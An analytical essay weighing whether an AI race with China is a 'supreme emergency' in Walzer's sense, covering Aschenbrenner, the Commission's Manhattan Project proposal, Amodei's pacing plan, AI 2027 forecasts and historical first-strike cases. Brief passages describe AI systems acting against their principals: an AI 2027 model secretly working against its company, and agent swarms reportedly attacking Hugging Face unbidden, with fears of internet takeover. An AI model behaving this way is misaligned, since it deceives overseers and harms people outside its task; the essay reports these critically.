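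A Chinese official who believed Aschenbrenner's first three premises would have good reason to fear a two-year American lead. With that lead, the United States would be too strong for anyone to hold it to its promise of non-interference. Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem, since he worries that rivals about to lose might make a last attempt at sabotage.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

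In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made its first recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report.

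The Commission's two specific proposals were that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that lets defence orders go ahead of other customers' orders. These measures would set aside ordinary budgeting and the normal queue for scarce goods. The recommendation does not include a budget, discuss the danger of losing control of AGI, or propose relaxing any safety rule.

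The Commission's definition of AGI is muddled. It describes AI that is "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that only equaled people would meet the first description, which is an ambitious form of AGI, but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. A program could achieve the first and still be years from the second, so it is hard to say what the United States would have if the program succeeded.

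The evidence in the report also falls well short of showing an emergency. The Commission found that the United States and its partners had an advantage in advanced chips, and that the United States led in computing power and AI models. It said China was advancing rapidly and pursuing many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models, but its key findings on AI do not identify a Chinese program aimed at AGI. The Commission warned that China's progress "threatens U.S. economic and military leadership" and may weaken deterrence in the Pacific, so the danger it described was mainly a loss of leadership, with some risk of war.

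A commissioner could reply that an advisory body ought to warn Congress early, because a secret Chinese program might be far advanced before anyone had proof of it. This resembles Churchill's case for mining Norwegian waters and has the same weakness, which is that the danger may come from somewhere else. But it is a better argument for spending money than for laying mines, because a government may insure itself against an unproven danger at its own taxpayers' expense but needs much better evidence before it puts other people's lives at risk.

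Members of the Commission kept pressing for the AGI project. In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed two of them, vice chair Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about the project and described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China. That month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order required the Department of Energy to bring together the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data on a platform where AI could speed up research. The stated aim was faster progress in science, energy and national security. Trump used the Commission's comparison, but the order did not set up a government race to AGI, and private companies continued to build the most capable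 models.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misguiding American AI policy. One difference she stresses is that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, while the heads of a few AI companies decide when to release a model. A launch would kill people within about half an hour, but the harm from a model comes later, if some people use it for biological weapons or cyberattacks. She quotes two other writers who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

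Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning against giving single individuals so much responsibility. Her main concern is that the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A crash program would leave it less time, because the dangerous systems would arrive sooner.

Aschenbrenner could use part of her argument to support his own. If a few chief executives hold this much power, and foreign spies can easily steal what their companies make, perhaps the government should take charge. The commissioners could add that they used the Manhattan Project only as a model of scale and urgency, and that nobody thinks AI is a bomb.

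These replies are fairly good arguments for government control but weaker arguments for a race. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were building and would know when they had built it. People disagree about what AGI is, and whoever built it first would immediately start racing to build something better. An emergency program with no recognisable end could go on indefinitely, but Walzer's exception is meant to be temporary.

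### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September 2026, at Trump's golf resort in Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted that there should be some regulation but gave no details. He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

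Trump's remark is about as strong as a claim of leadership can be, but he did not say what the loser would lose. It might be export markets, influence or independence, and only the loss of independence could meet the seriousness condition. He was clearer about what he was willing to set aside, since he treated most checks on AI development as a threat to the American lead.

His policy later that month was mild for a government facing mortal danger. On 29 September he and the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."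 In May 1940, by contrast, Parliament gave British ministers power over the labour and property of everyone in the country. The accord's terms suggest that the White House did not believe there was an emergency, though governments can misjudge the danger they are in.

Trump's supporters have partly explained what winning might mean. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can produce the open-weight model (one that anyone may download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models, because people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and he says this gives China huge leverage in the developing world. If he is right, China has held one kind of AI lead for some time without endangering the survival of any free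 country, so a supreme emergency would have to come from the race to superintelligence.

### Amodei's grave danger and his slower pace

Trump was speaking a day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for much more caution than Trump or the Commission does. Yet Amodei believes that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a view he shares with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

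Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the two reasons Amodei gives. Amodei expects CCP-associated projects to run risks of losing control that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided the risks, China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones, which goes beyond commercial leadership. If military domination meant the end of self-government, it would be the sort of danger Walzer meant by "supreme emergency", though Amodei does not use that term when he makes the claim.

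Much of the essay is about a different danger, AI itself. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the harm will be worse if AI grows more powerful without safeguards.

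Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing whatever its competitors decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check the other's compliance. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

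Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, since otherwise those projects might overtake them. Aschenbrenner reasons in the same way when he speaks of using up part of a lead for the sake of safety.

That stock may be too small for what Amodei wants. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If the lead in models is six months, democracies could slow down by six months at most, short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. To get the rest, they would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei favours both, through controls on chip exports and talks with Beijing. The two may conflict, because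 China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

So Amodei reluctantly gives up any caution that would take longer than the lead allows. This matters for the claim of emergency because the danger he dates most precisely, on a timetable of months, comes from AI that nobody controls. He gives no timetable for a Chinese military takeover. In Walzer's terms, a Chinese lead is for now "serious but not close", and it restricts what Amodei thinks democracies may do about the closer danger. The internet takeover he describes would be enormously expensive but not a massacre, so it does not clearly qualify as a supreme emergency either.

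In late November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Trump was less enthusiastic about going further, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

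Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even a lead of a few months over China would be longer than these delays, so fear of China does not explain why they are so short.

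Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic sells the technology that he says democracies must be first to build. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of promoting an AI cold war. Amodei also asks for legal limits on the speed of the race, which a chief executive who wanted only to profit from it would probably not do, although limits that apply to every company do less harm to any one of them. He says that coordinated pacing need not take away developers' commercial advantage.

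### Bauschard's missing links

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei goes from "China might lead in AI" to "China could dominate the world" without explaining the steps. Different countries may lead in models, robots and cyber defence. A country whose model scores high on a test still has to obtain minerals, build factories, train engineers and organise military units before it has a fleet of drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it gives one side a specific ability that the other cannot counter, such as disabling American weapons in a way that American defences fail to detect.

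Amodei could answer that AI good enough to automate research and engineering would speed up all of those steps. That is why he and Aschenbrenner care so much about AI that improves AI. The answer is reasonable, but such a system would be much more powerful than one that is a few months ahead on tests. It is also unclear how long the factories would take, and a rival could use that time to respond.

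Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's views. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same AI will obey the Chinese state. This objection is only partly fair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would either lose control of their AI or keep control and use it to dominate others. But an American project might also lose control, and if it didn't, other countries would have to trust Washington with the same overwhelming power. Amodei's argument for an American lead therefore depends on his beliefs that American companies are more careful and that democracies are safer owners, as much as on his claims about drones.

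Most worryingly, Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. They might fear that an overwhelming American lead would soon take away their chance to act. Amodei would probably say that a Chinese lead is more dangerous still, and that talks and a hotline can reduce the risk of a clash. But if the race might itself provoke a war, anyone who justifies it as a way to escape catastrophe has to take that war into account.

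### National security and everyone else's

Some critics object that Americans treat the security of the United States as if it were the security of the world. A careless race could harm people in Brazil or India whichever country won it. Those people have no say in American or Chinese policy, and they might also fear domination by either power. On Walzer's account, an American may still argue from the danger to the United States alone. But he would then have to defend imposing risks on Brazilians to protect Americans, which is harder than defending a policy meant to protect everyone.

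Aschenbrenner has a reply that does not depend on American interests. He says he doesn't know which values are right, and he believes in freedom and democracy because they let people experiment and correct their mistakes. A dictatorship that could never fall would end that process for everyone under its power, wherever they lived. This is a serious reason to fear a Chinese victory, but also to prevent any government, including an American one, from gaining such power. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone would find it difficult to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and he hopes the American constitutional tradition would be enough to restrain those who had it.

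## The AI 2027 scenario and whether short timelines make a danger imminent

Amodei gives no date for a Chinese military takeover. People who think the danger is urgent usually point to forecasts that superintelligence is close. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month history of the next few years in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and most of his co-authors are forecasters or researchers in AI safety and policy. They based the story on trends in AI and about 25 tabletop exercises, and they describe it as a prediction, not a recommendation.

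### Two months ahead of DeepCent

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. The president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. By August OpenBrain's AI does most of the company's research, and DeepCent is two months behind.

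In AI 2027, the mood in the White House is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. Defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The president's circle believes the country must keep building more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". Officials plan to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the lead shrinks, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

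In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is secretly working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using the model. The managers hesitate, because a pause could give China the lead "and with it, control over the future."

The managers are reasoning as if they faced a supreme emergency, since they would risk everyone's lives to avoid falling behind. Yet the United States is ahead at this point, and its officials are asking "what if?" about powers nobody has used yet. By the same reasoning, the Chinese officials in the story have a better case. China is behind, with half of OpenBrain's computing power, and they expect the gap to grow. Some of them want to move against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

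### How the authors' dates moved

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that when the group started writing, the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but the authors' medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", which does everything the best engineer at an AI company can do but much faster and more cheaply, was 2030, while in the story it arrives in March 2027.

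A July 2025 update made the forecast's median a year and a half later. The forecasters then switched to a similar milestone, the "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write AI 2027, found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In the summer the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put it at 70 to 90%.

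The forecast moved much further on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

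They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, that puts the real speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 most of the acceleration disappears.

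### How far AI has come, and what others expect

By late 2026 AI is speeding up its own development. Its judgement about which experiments are worth running, long considered a human strength, is also catching up with people's. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched human experts on a set of research problems with checkable answers. Nobody has yet built a superhuman AI researcher, but a serious forecast now puts one about a year away. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. That is the earliest date they consider realistic, and the most likely date may be years later.

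Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as AI on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
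- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2047.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before AI could outperform nearly every lawyer, accountant and manager at a reasonable price. The panel's definition also leaves out AI that its owner keeps private. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models for its own research for months. A company or state that did the same could have such a model while the panel was still correctly reporting that AGI had not arrived.

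The panel's later dates also deserve some scepticism, because AI quickly came close to one of its short-term forecasts. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The median expert expected the record to reach 3 hours and 24 minutes by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered months before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

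People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults, and found that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff see the newest models first, but they also work for a company that profits from high expectations.

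Anthropic has also predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the November revision, gave this about a 6% chance. So people who follow the subject closely have disagreed about the next year or two as well as about the next 25 years.

### Three meanings of "imminent"

When people call a danger imminent, they may mean that it is near in time, that it is nearly certain, or that now is the last chance to prevent it. These often go together. When a tank column is at the border, an attack is near, almost certain, and hard to stop once the tanks have crossed.

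The last chance to prevent a harm can come before the harm is near or certain. For example, a person bitten by a dog that may have rabies usually feels well for weeks, and may never fall ill, since the dog may have been healthy. But the vaccine works only before symptoms begin, and after that rabies is almost always fatal, so the last chance to act is in the days after the bite.

Walzer's imminence condition requires that the danger be near and that no other adequate means of averting it remain. It does not require certainty, since he defends the early bombing of Germany as a wager. A government may face its last chance to use one particular measure, such as bombing a data centre before the rival moves it underground, but it has not met Walzer's condition if better security, deterrence and negotiation remain available.

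A short timeline supports the claim that advanced AI is near. Anyone who claims that the danger is imminent also has to show how soon harm would follow and what could still prevent it.

### From the machine to the harm

The November forecast predicts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive if nobody deliberately slows development. It is based on progress at Anthropic, an American company. If it is right, it suggests that an American company will probably reach this milestone first. For China to lead, a Chinese project would have to overtake the American companies or steal what they had built.

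The AI researcher would then have to produce superintelligence. In *AI 2027* this takes from August to December. But *AI 2027* also says that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so that year's progress might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Someone must then turn the AI into usable power. Even in the scenario, bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's AI. The rival's defences must also fail. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. They also cite analysts who think spies would soon wipe out any advantage. Finally, the leading government must keep control of its AI and choose to use it against other peoples.

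If any of these steps fails, losing the race is much less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive strategic advantage, the winner cannot dominate the losers, who may catch up.

Another survey of the expert panel gives a rough idea of how long after AI's arrival the harm might come. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts assumed that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks, then estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Even assuming that very powerful AI comes soon, these experts place most of the risk decades later.

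The question was about mass death from any use or failure of AI, and a rival could subjugate a country without killing a tenth of humanity. So the panel's figures don't measure the chance of Chinese domination. But they do show that a person can expect AI to arrive soon without expecting the catastrophe at the same time.

### Why the last chance might come early

A defender of the emergency claim can accept all of this and still argue that waiting is fatal, because a small lead grows quickly once AI does most AI research. By the time a rival has a visible weapon, it may be too late to stop it.

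In the *AI 2027* scenario, by August 2027 AI makes American research on better algorithms 25 times faster than it would be without AI, and Chinese research 10 times faster. The American lead therefore grows each month by 15 months of ordinary progress. If China were ahead instead, the United States might have only a few weeks to respond, during which China would have nothing more threatening than an excellent research tool.

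According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance think such a gap could only widen. They also think the leader could then use threats or force to shut down every other AI program, which would make its position permanent.

But the gap might not keep growing. *AI 2027* also notes that research runs into diminishing returns and physical limits, and that faster research reaches those limits sooner. Suppose that 5 to 10 years of progress at ordinary speed remain before the limits. The leader, at 25 times that speed, would reach them in about 2.5 to 5 months, while the follower, at 10 times, would need 6 to 12 months. If both start level and keep to those speeds, the follower catches up in algorithms roughly 4 to 7 months after the leader reaches the limits.

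On these assumptions, the leader's advantage in algorithms is temporary. It becomes permanent only if the leader can turn it into decisive power within months, for example by disabling its rival. The leader might also stay ahead in other ways, such as by owning more chips.

Someone could also argue that nearness matters only because a distant danger usually leaves time for other remedies. On this view, if those remedies will be gone next month, it doesn't matter that the harm is three years away.

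This is a good objection to treating nearness as a matter of dates alone. But a danger is also easier to identify when it is near. As Churchill's plan for Norway showed, a government that acts early can harm innocent people to stop a danger that then comes from somewhere else. The rabies case is easier because the doctor has a bite as evidence and gives the injection to the person it protects. Bombing a data centre because of a forecast would put other people's lives at risk before anything comparable to the bite had happened.

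### A worked calendar

The last useful moment to begin a response, in months from today, is the number of months until the rival's AI arrives, plus the months the rival needs to turn its lead into domination, minus the months the response takes. The table assumes that the AI arrives in 24 months.

| Time from arrival to domination | Last start if the response takes 18 months | Last start if it takes 30 months |
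|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | 6 months ago |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 6 |
| 36 months | Month 42 | Month 30 |

All six results use the same arrival date, but their deadlines differ by up to four years. If domination takes 12 to 36 months after AGI arrives and the response takes 18, a government can wait 18 to 42 months before starting. If domination is immediate and the response takes 30 months, the government should have started six months ago. So "AGI in two years" does not by itself give a deadline.

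Nobody has direct evidence that superintelligence would let a country dominate its rivals immediately, because no country has ever had it. The case for immediate domination rests on the expected speed of an intelligence explosion and on the idea that superhuman hackers could disable an enemy without waiting for factories. AI's recent acceleration makes the expected speed more believable, but it is much weaker evidence for the claim about hackers, which depends on how well military networks and nuclear forces resist attack.

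A delay of one to three years has more ordinary evidence behind it, since armed forces take time to buy equipment, test it and learn to use it. But that evidence comes from organisations run by people, and AI might speed up the work. The delay could also be indefinite if nuclear deterrence holds. The figures of 12 and 36 months are reasonable guesses.

How long a government needs to respond depends on the response it chooses. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models with a single directive. New chip factories or a treaty with inspections could easily take 30 months or longer. An air strike on a data centre would take much less time once the plans and forces were ready.

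This is a problem for anyone who cites short timelines to excuse a forbidden measure. The slow responses, which have to begin early, mostly need no excuse. They include stronger security, more chips and diplomacy. The violent responses are mostly quick, so a government can usually leave them until much later, when it knows more. Even the worst result in the table is therefore mainly a reason to start the lawful work at once.

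A hawk could fairly reply that the chance to use quick measures can expire too. In *AI 2027* the American cyberattacks fail because China has already protected its computers, and an earlier attack might have worked. But that deadline depends on what the rival is building, so a government has to look for evidence of that. It could not work out from the arrival date of AGI when the opportunity was about to close.

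### Acting on a disputed forecast

Walzer wants more than a sincere forecast. He wants leaders to study the case as closely as possible and avoid self-serving judgements. *AI 2027* does well by that standard. The organisation behind it publishes its reasoning, grades its own predictions, invites corrections and doesn't sell AI.

AI 2027 can still be useful even though experts disagree with its forecast, because they disagree about most serious dangers and a government that waited for agreement would rarely act. But the disagreement matters a great deal for a forbidden measure, because Walzer says that a leader must take any alternative that has a reasonable chance of working. If there is a reasonable chance that dangerous AI is ten years off, there is usually also a reasonable chance that security, deterrence or negotiation will have time to work. A government that believes otherwise must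 explain why the later forecasts don't have a reasonable chance of being right.

The hawk may object that this rule could leave a country helpless if the early forecast turns out to be correct. That risk is a real drawback of Walzer's strictness, but it is smaller when the country can prepare by lawful means in the meantime.

The record of revised dates makes a forecast even harder to use as a deadline. Suppose an official needs 18 months to respond, expects domination to follow the milestone immediately, and relies on the group's latest dates. When the forecast was late 2029, the official had to start by around spring 2028. When Kokotajlo's date moved to mid-2028, that deadline moved to around the end of 2026. After the November revision, it fell between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so it had already passed. The milestone also became harder to reach, which makes the shift more striking.

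The forecasters are more trustworthy for having changed their dates when the evidence changed, and their latest change was towards an earlier date. But their central estimate moved by roughly two years within a year, while the official's decision depended on a margin of months. A government can adjust its spending on chips or security when a forecast changes, but it cannot undo an attack that killed people.

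The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. The AI Futures Project made this assumption explicit in the summer of 2026, after finding that its members had not been consistent about it. The dates therefore cannot prove that governments or companies are unable to slow AI development.

The story's predictions about technology have also held up better than its predictions about the Chinese state. The authors consider the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", to have been very accurate. In the chapter for the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up", Beijing nationalises AI research and gathers its chips at one enormous site. The authors wrote in their summer review that this did not seem to have happened. They said they were not experts on China, but would probably have heard if the country had merged its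 AI projects. They were right to expect rapid progress in AI, but the hostile national project that would make it an emergency for other countries had not appeared.

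## The wars of 1701 and 1967 and the test for striking first, applied to China's AI program

Even if Beijing had merged its AI projects, as *AI 2027* predicted, other countries would not have gained a right to attack them. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) uses the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, and the Six Day War of 1967 to work out when a state may strike first.

Walzer's test of sufficient threat is easier to meet than a supreme emergency because it permits less. A state that rightly strikes first must still obey the war convention, so it may attack enemy forces but not civilians. In a supreme emergency a state may kill innocent civilians, and Walzer requires a closer and far worse danger before he allows that. Britain had ample cause for war in September 1939, but on his account its supreme emergency began about nine months later. If a rival's AI program would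 not justify even a first strike on military targets, it can hardly be a supreme emergency.

### Between Bacon and Webster

Walzer imagines a spectrum of cases in which a state might strike first. At one end is a formula that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1842 during a dispute with Britain over a raid that had destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*. Webster held that a state may strike first only when its need for self-defence is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Walzer compares this to throwing up one's arms just before a blow lands. Hardly anyone would deny a state the right to strike first in such a case. But governments often have days or weeks to think about a war they see coming, and Webster's formula does not help them.

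Preventive war is at the other end. In the early 17th century the English philosopher Francis Bacon advised rulers to make sure that no neighbour became more able to harm them by gaining territory or even trade. He thought a "just fear of an imminent danger" was a lawful cause of war, even if the neighbour had not struck. Rulers who followed this advice would act on dangers much further off than hours or days, and would assume that a stronger neighbour will be hostile.

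Walzer reconstructs the case for preventive war in two steps. First, the balance of power protects everyone's liberty, so it is worth fighting for. Second, it is better to fight early, because a state that waits will have to fight anyway, on a larger scale and at worse odds. If "AI lead" replaces "balance of power", this is very close to the argument that the United States must act before China pulls ahead.

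Walzer finds the argument plausible but thinks it would produce endless wars, since states are always gaining and losing power. Edmund Burke complained in 1760 that the balance of power had already caused "innumerable and fruitless wars". Nobody could properly calculate the consequences either, because that would require knowing how all the unfought wars would have turned out.

His main objection concerns the people a first strike would kill. Soldiers massing for an attack have made themselves part of a threat, but soldiers whose country is merely getting stronger may be doing nothing wrong, and a government that kills them can give only its own prediction as a reason. The objection applies even more strongly to killing engineers in a data centre.

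### France in 1701

Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700 and left his throne to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had spent decades expanding his territory, and he refused to bar Anjou from inheriting France as well, so one king might eventually rule both countries. Britain, Austria and the Dutch went to war to prevent a union of the two crowns.

In the 1750s, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel drew up a rule that fitted this case. If a state that has shown injustice, greed or a thirst for rule is about to receive "a formidable augmentation of power", its neighbours may ask it for guarantees. If it makes difficulties about giving them, they may use force. Yet Vattel conceded that the allies had been "too suspicious".

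Walzer accepts the concession but rejects the rule. Spain had invited Anjou for its own reasons, and Jonathan Swift suggested at the time that the two kingdoms had separate policies. Louis's refusal to make promises about the distant future showed what he hoped for, but not what he planned. If France and Spain had drawn closer, Britain and Austria could have done the same and waited to see what Louis did.

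Later historians give the allies a stronger case. John Lynn's *The Wars of Louis XIV* (1999) describes how, in February 1701, after Louis had accepted the inheritance, French troops took over fortresses in the Spanish Netherlands that the Dutch had garrisoned as a barrier against France. Later that year Louis recognised the exiled James Stuart as king of England. So France had done more than grow in power, and the war was less purely preventive than Walzer suggests. This makes 1701 a weaker example but doesn't undermine his principle, since seizing a neighbour's line of defence is the sort of hostile act he tells governments to look for.

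Vattel's rule fits the argument about China well. Hawks point to the Communist Party's record, expect AGI to bring a formidable increase in power, and doubt that any guarantee would hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war would be most tempting when a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. But the rule also fits the United States as Beijing might describe it, and nobody has offered China a binding guarantee either.

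### Israel in 1967

In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials spread false reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt put its forces on maximum alert on 14 May, began moving them into the Sinai, and four days later expelled the United Nations force stationed there. On 22 May President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, although Israel had repeatedly said it would treat this as a cause for war. A week later he announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Jordan then placed its army under Egyptian command, and Iraq joined the alliance the day before Israel attacked on 5 June.

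Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first. Nasser would have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without a fight. But Egypt could leave its regular troops there indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists whom it could not keep in uniform for long. If Israel had accepted the situation, it would have been open to attack at any time. Walzer calls its first strike "a clear case of legitimate anticipation".

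Historians and lawyers have since argued about nearly every part of this. Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002) describes an Egyptian plan for a first strike in late May, which Nasser called off, so Israel may have been in more danger than Walzer knew. John Quigley, in *The Six-Day War and Israeli Self-Defense* (2013), uses declassified documents to argue that Egypt was not about to attack and that Israeli leaders knew it. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet during the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that "we decided to attack him."

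Begin's remark weakens Walzer's argument less than it seems to, because Walzer never claimed that an Egyptian attack was coming. A stronger objection is that Israel might have been able to wait a little longer. American intelligence expected Israel to win quickly, and Egypt's vice president was due in Washington for talks on 7 June, two days after the strike. Israel's position was deteriorating, but 1967 is not the clear case Walzer says it is.

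### What counts as a sufficient threat

Walzer's test for striking first is stricter than Bacon's but looser than Webster's. A state may strike first when an enemy shows a manifest intent to injure it, when active preparations make that intent "a positive danger", and when waiting, or doing anything except fighting, "greatly magnifies the risk". The threat must be to the state's territory or political independence. Walzer requires particular signs in the present, whereas Vattel accepted signs of past ambition.

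A state can have the required intent without planning to attack. Nasser met this condition because he set out to put Israel in danger and his troop movements served no more limited purpose.

Someone who favours an early strike on China could argue that an overwhelming Chinese lead in AI might leave other countries as exposed as Israel was in 1967 with an Egyptian army on its border, even if China never attacked. But an army in the Sinai was of little use to Egypt except against Israel, whereas countries build AI to run factories, find new drugs and make money. A Chinese lead could therefore leave others exposed without anyone in Beijing having intended it. To show a threat, someone arguing for a strike needs evidence of what China intends to do with its AI.

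### China's stated and suspected aims

In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science, health care and public services. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, Beijing called on states to be prudent about military AI and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. Governments seldom announce hostile plans, so these statements are weak evidence of good intentions, but they do not show the manifest hostile intent that the test requires.

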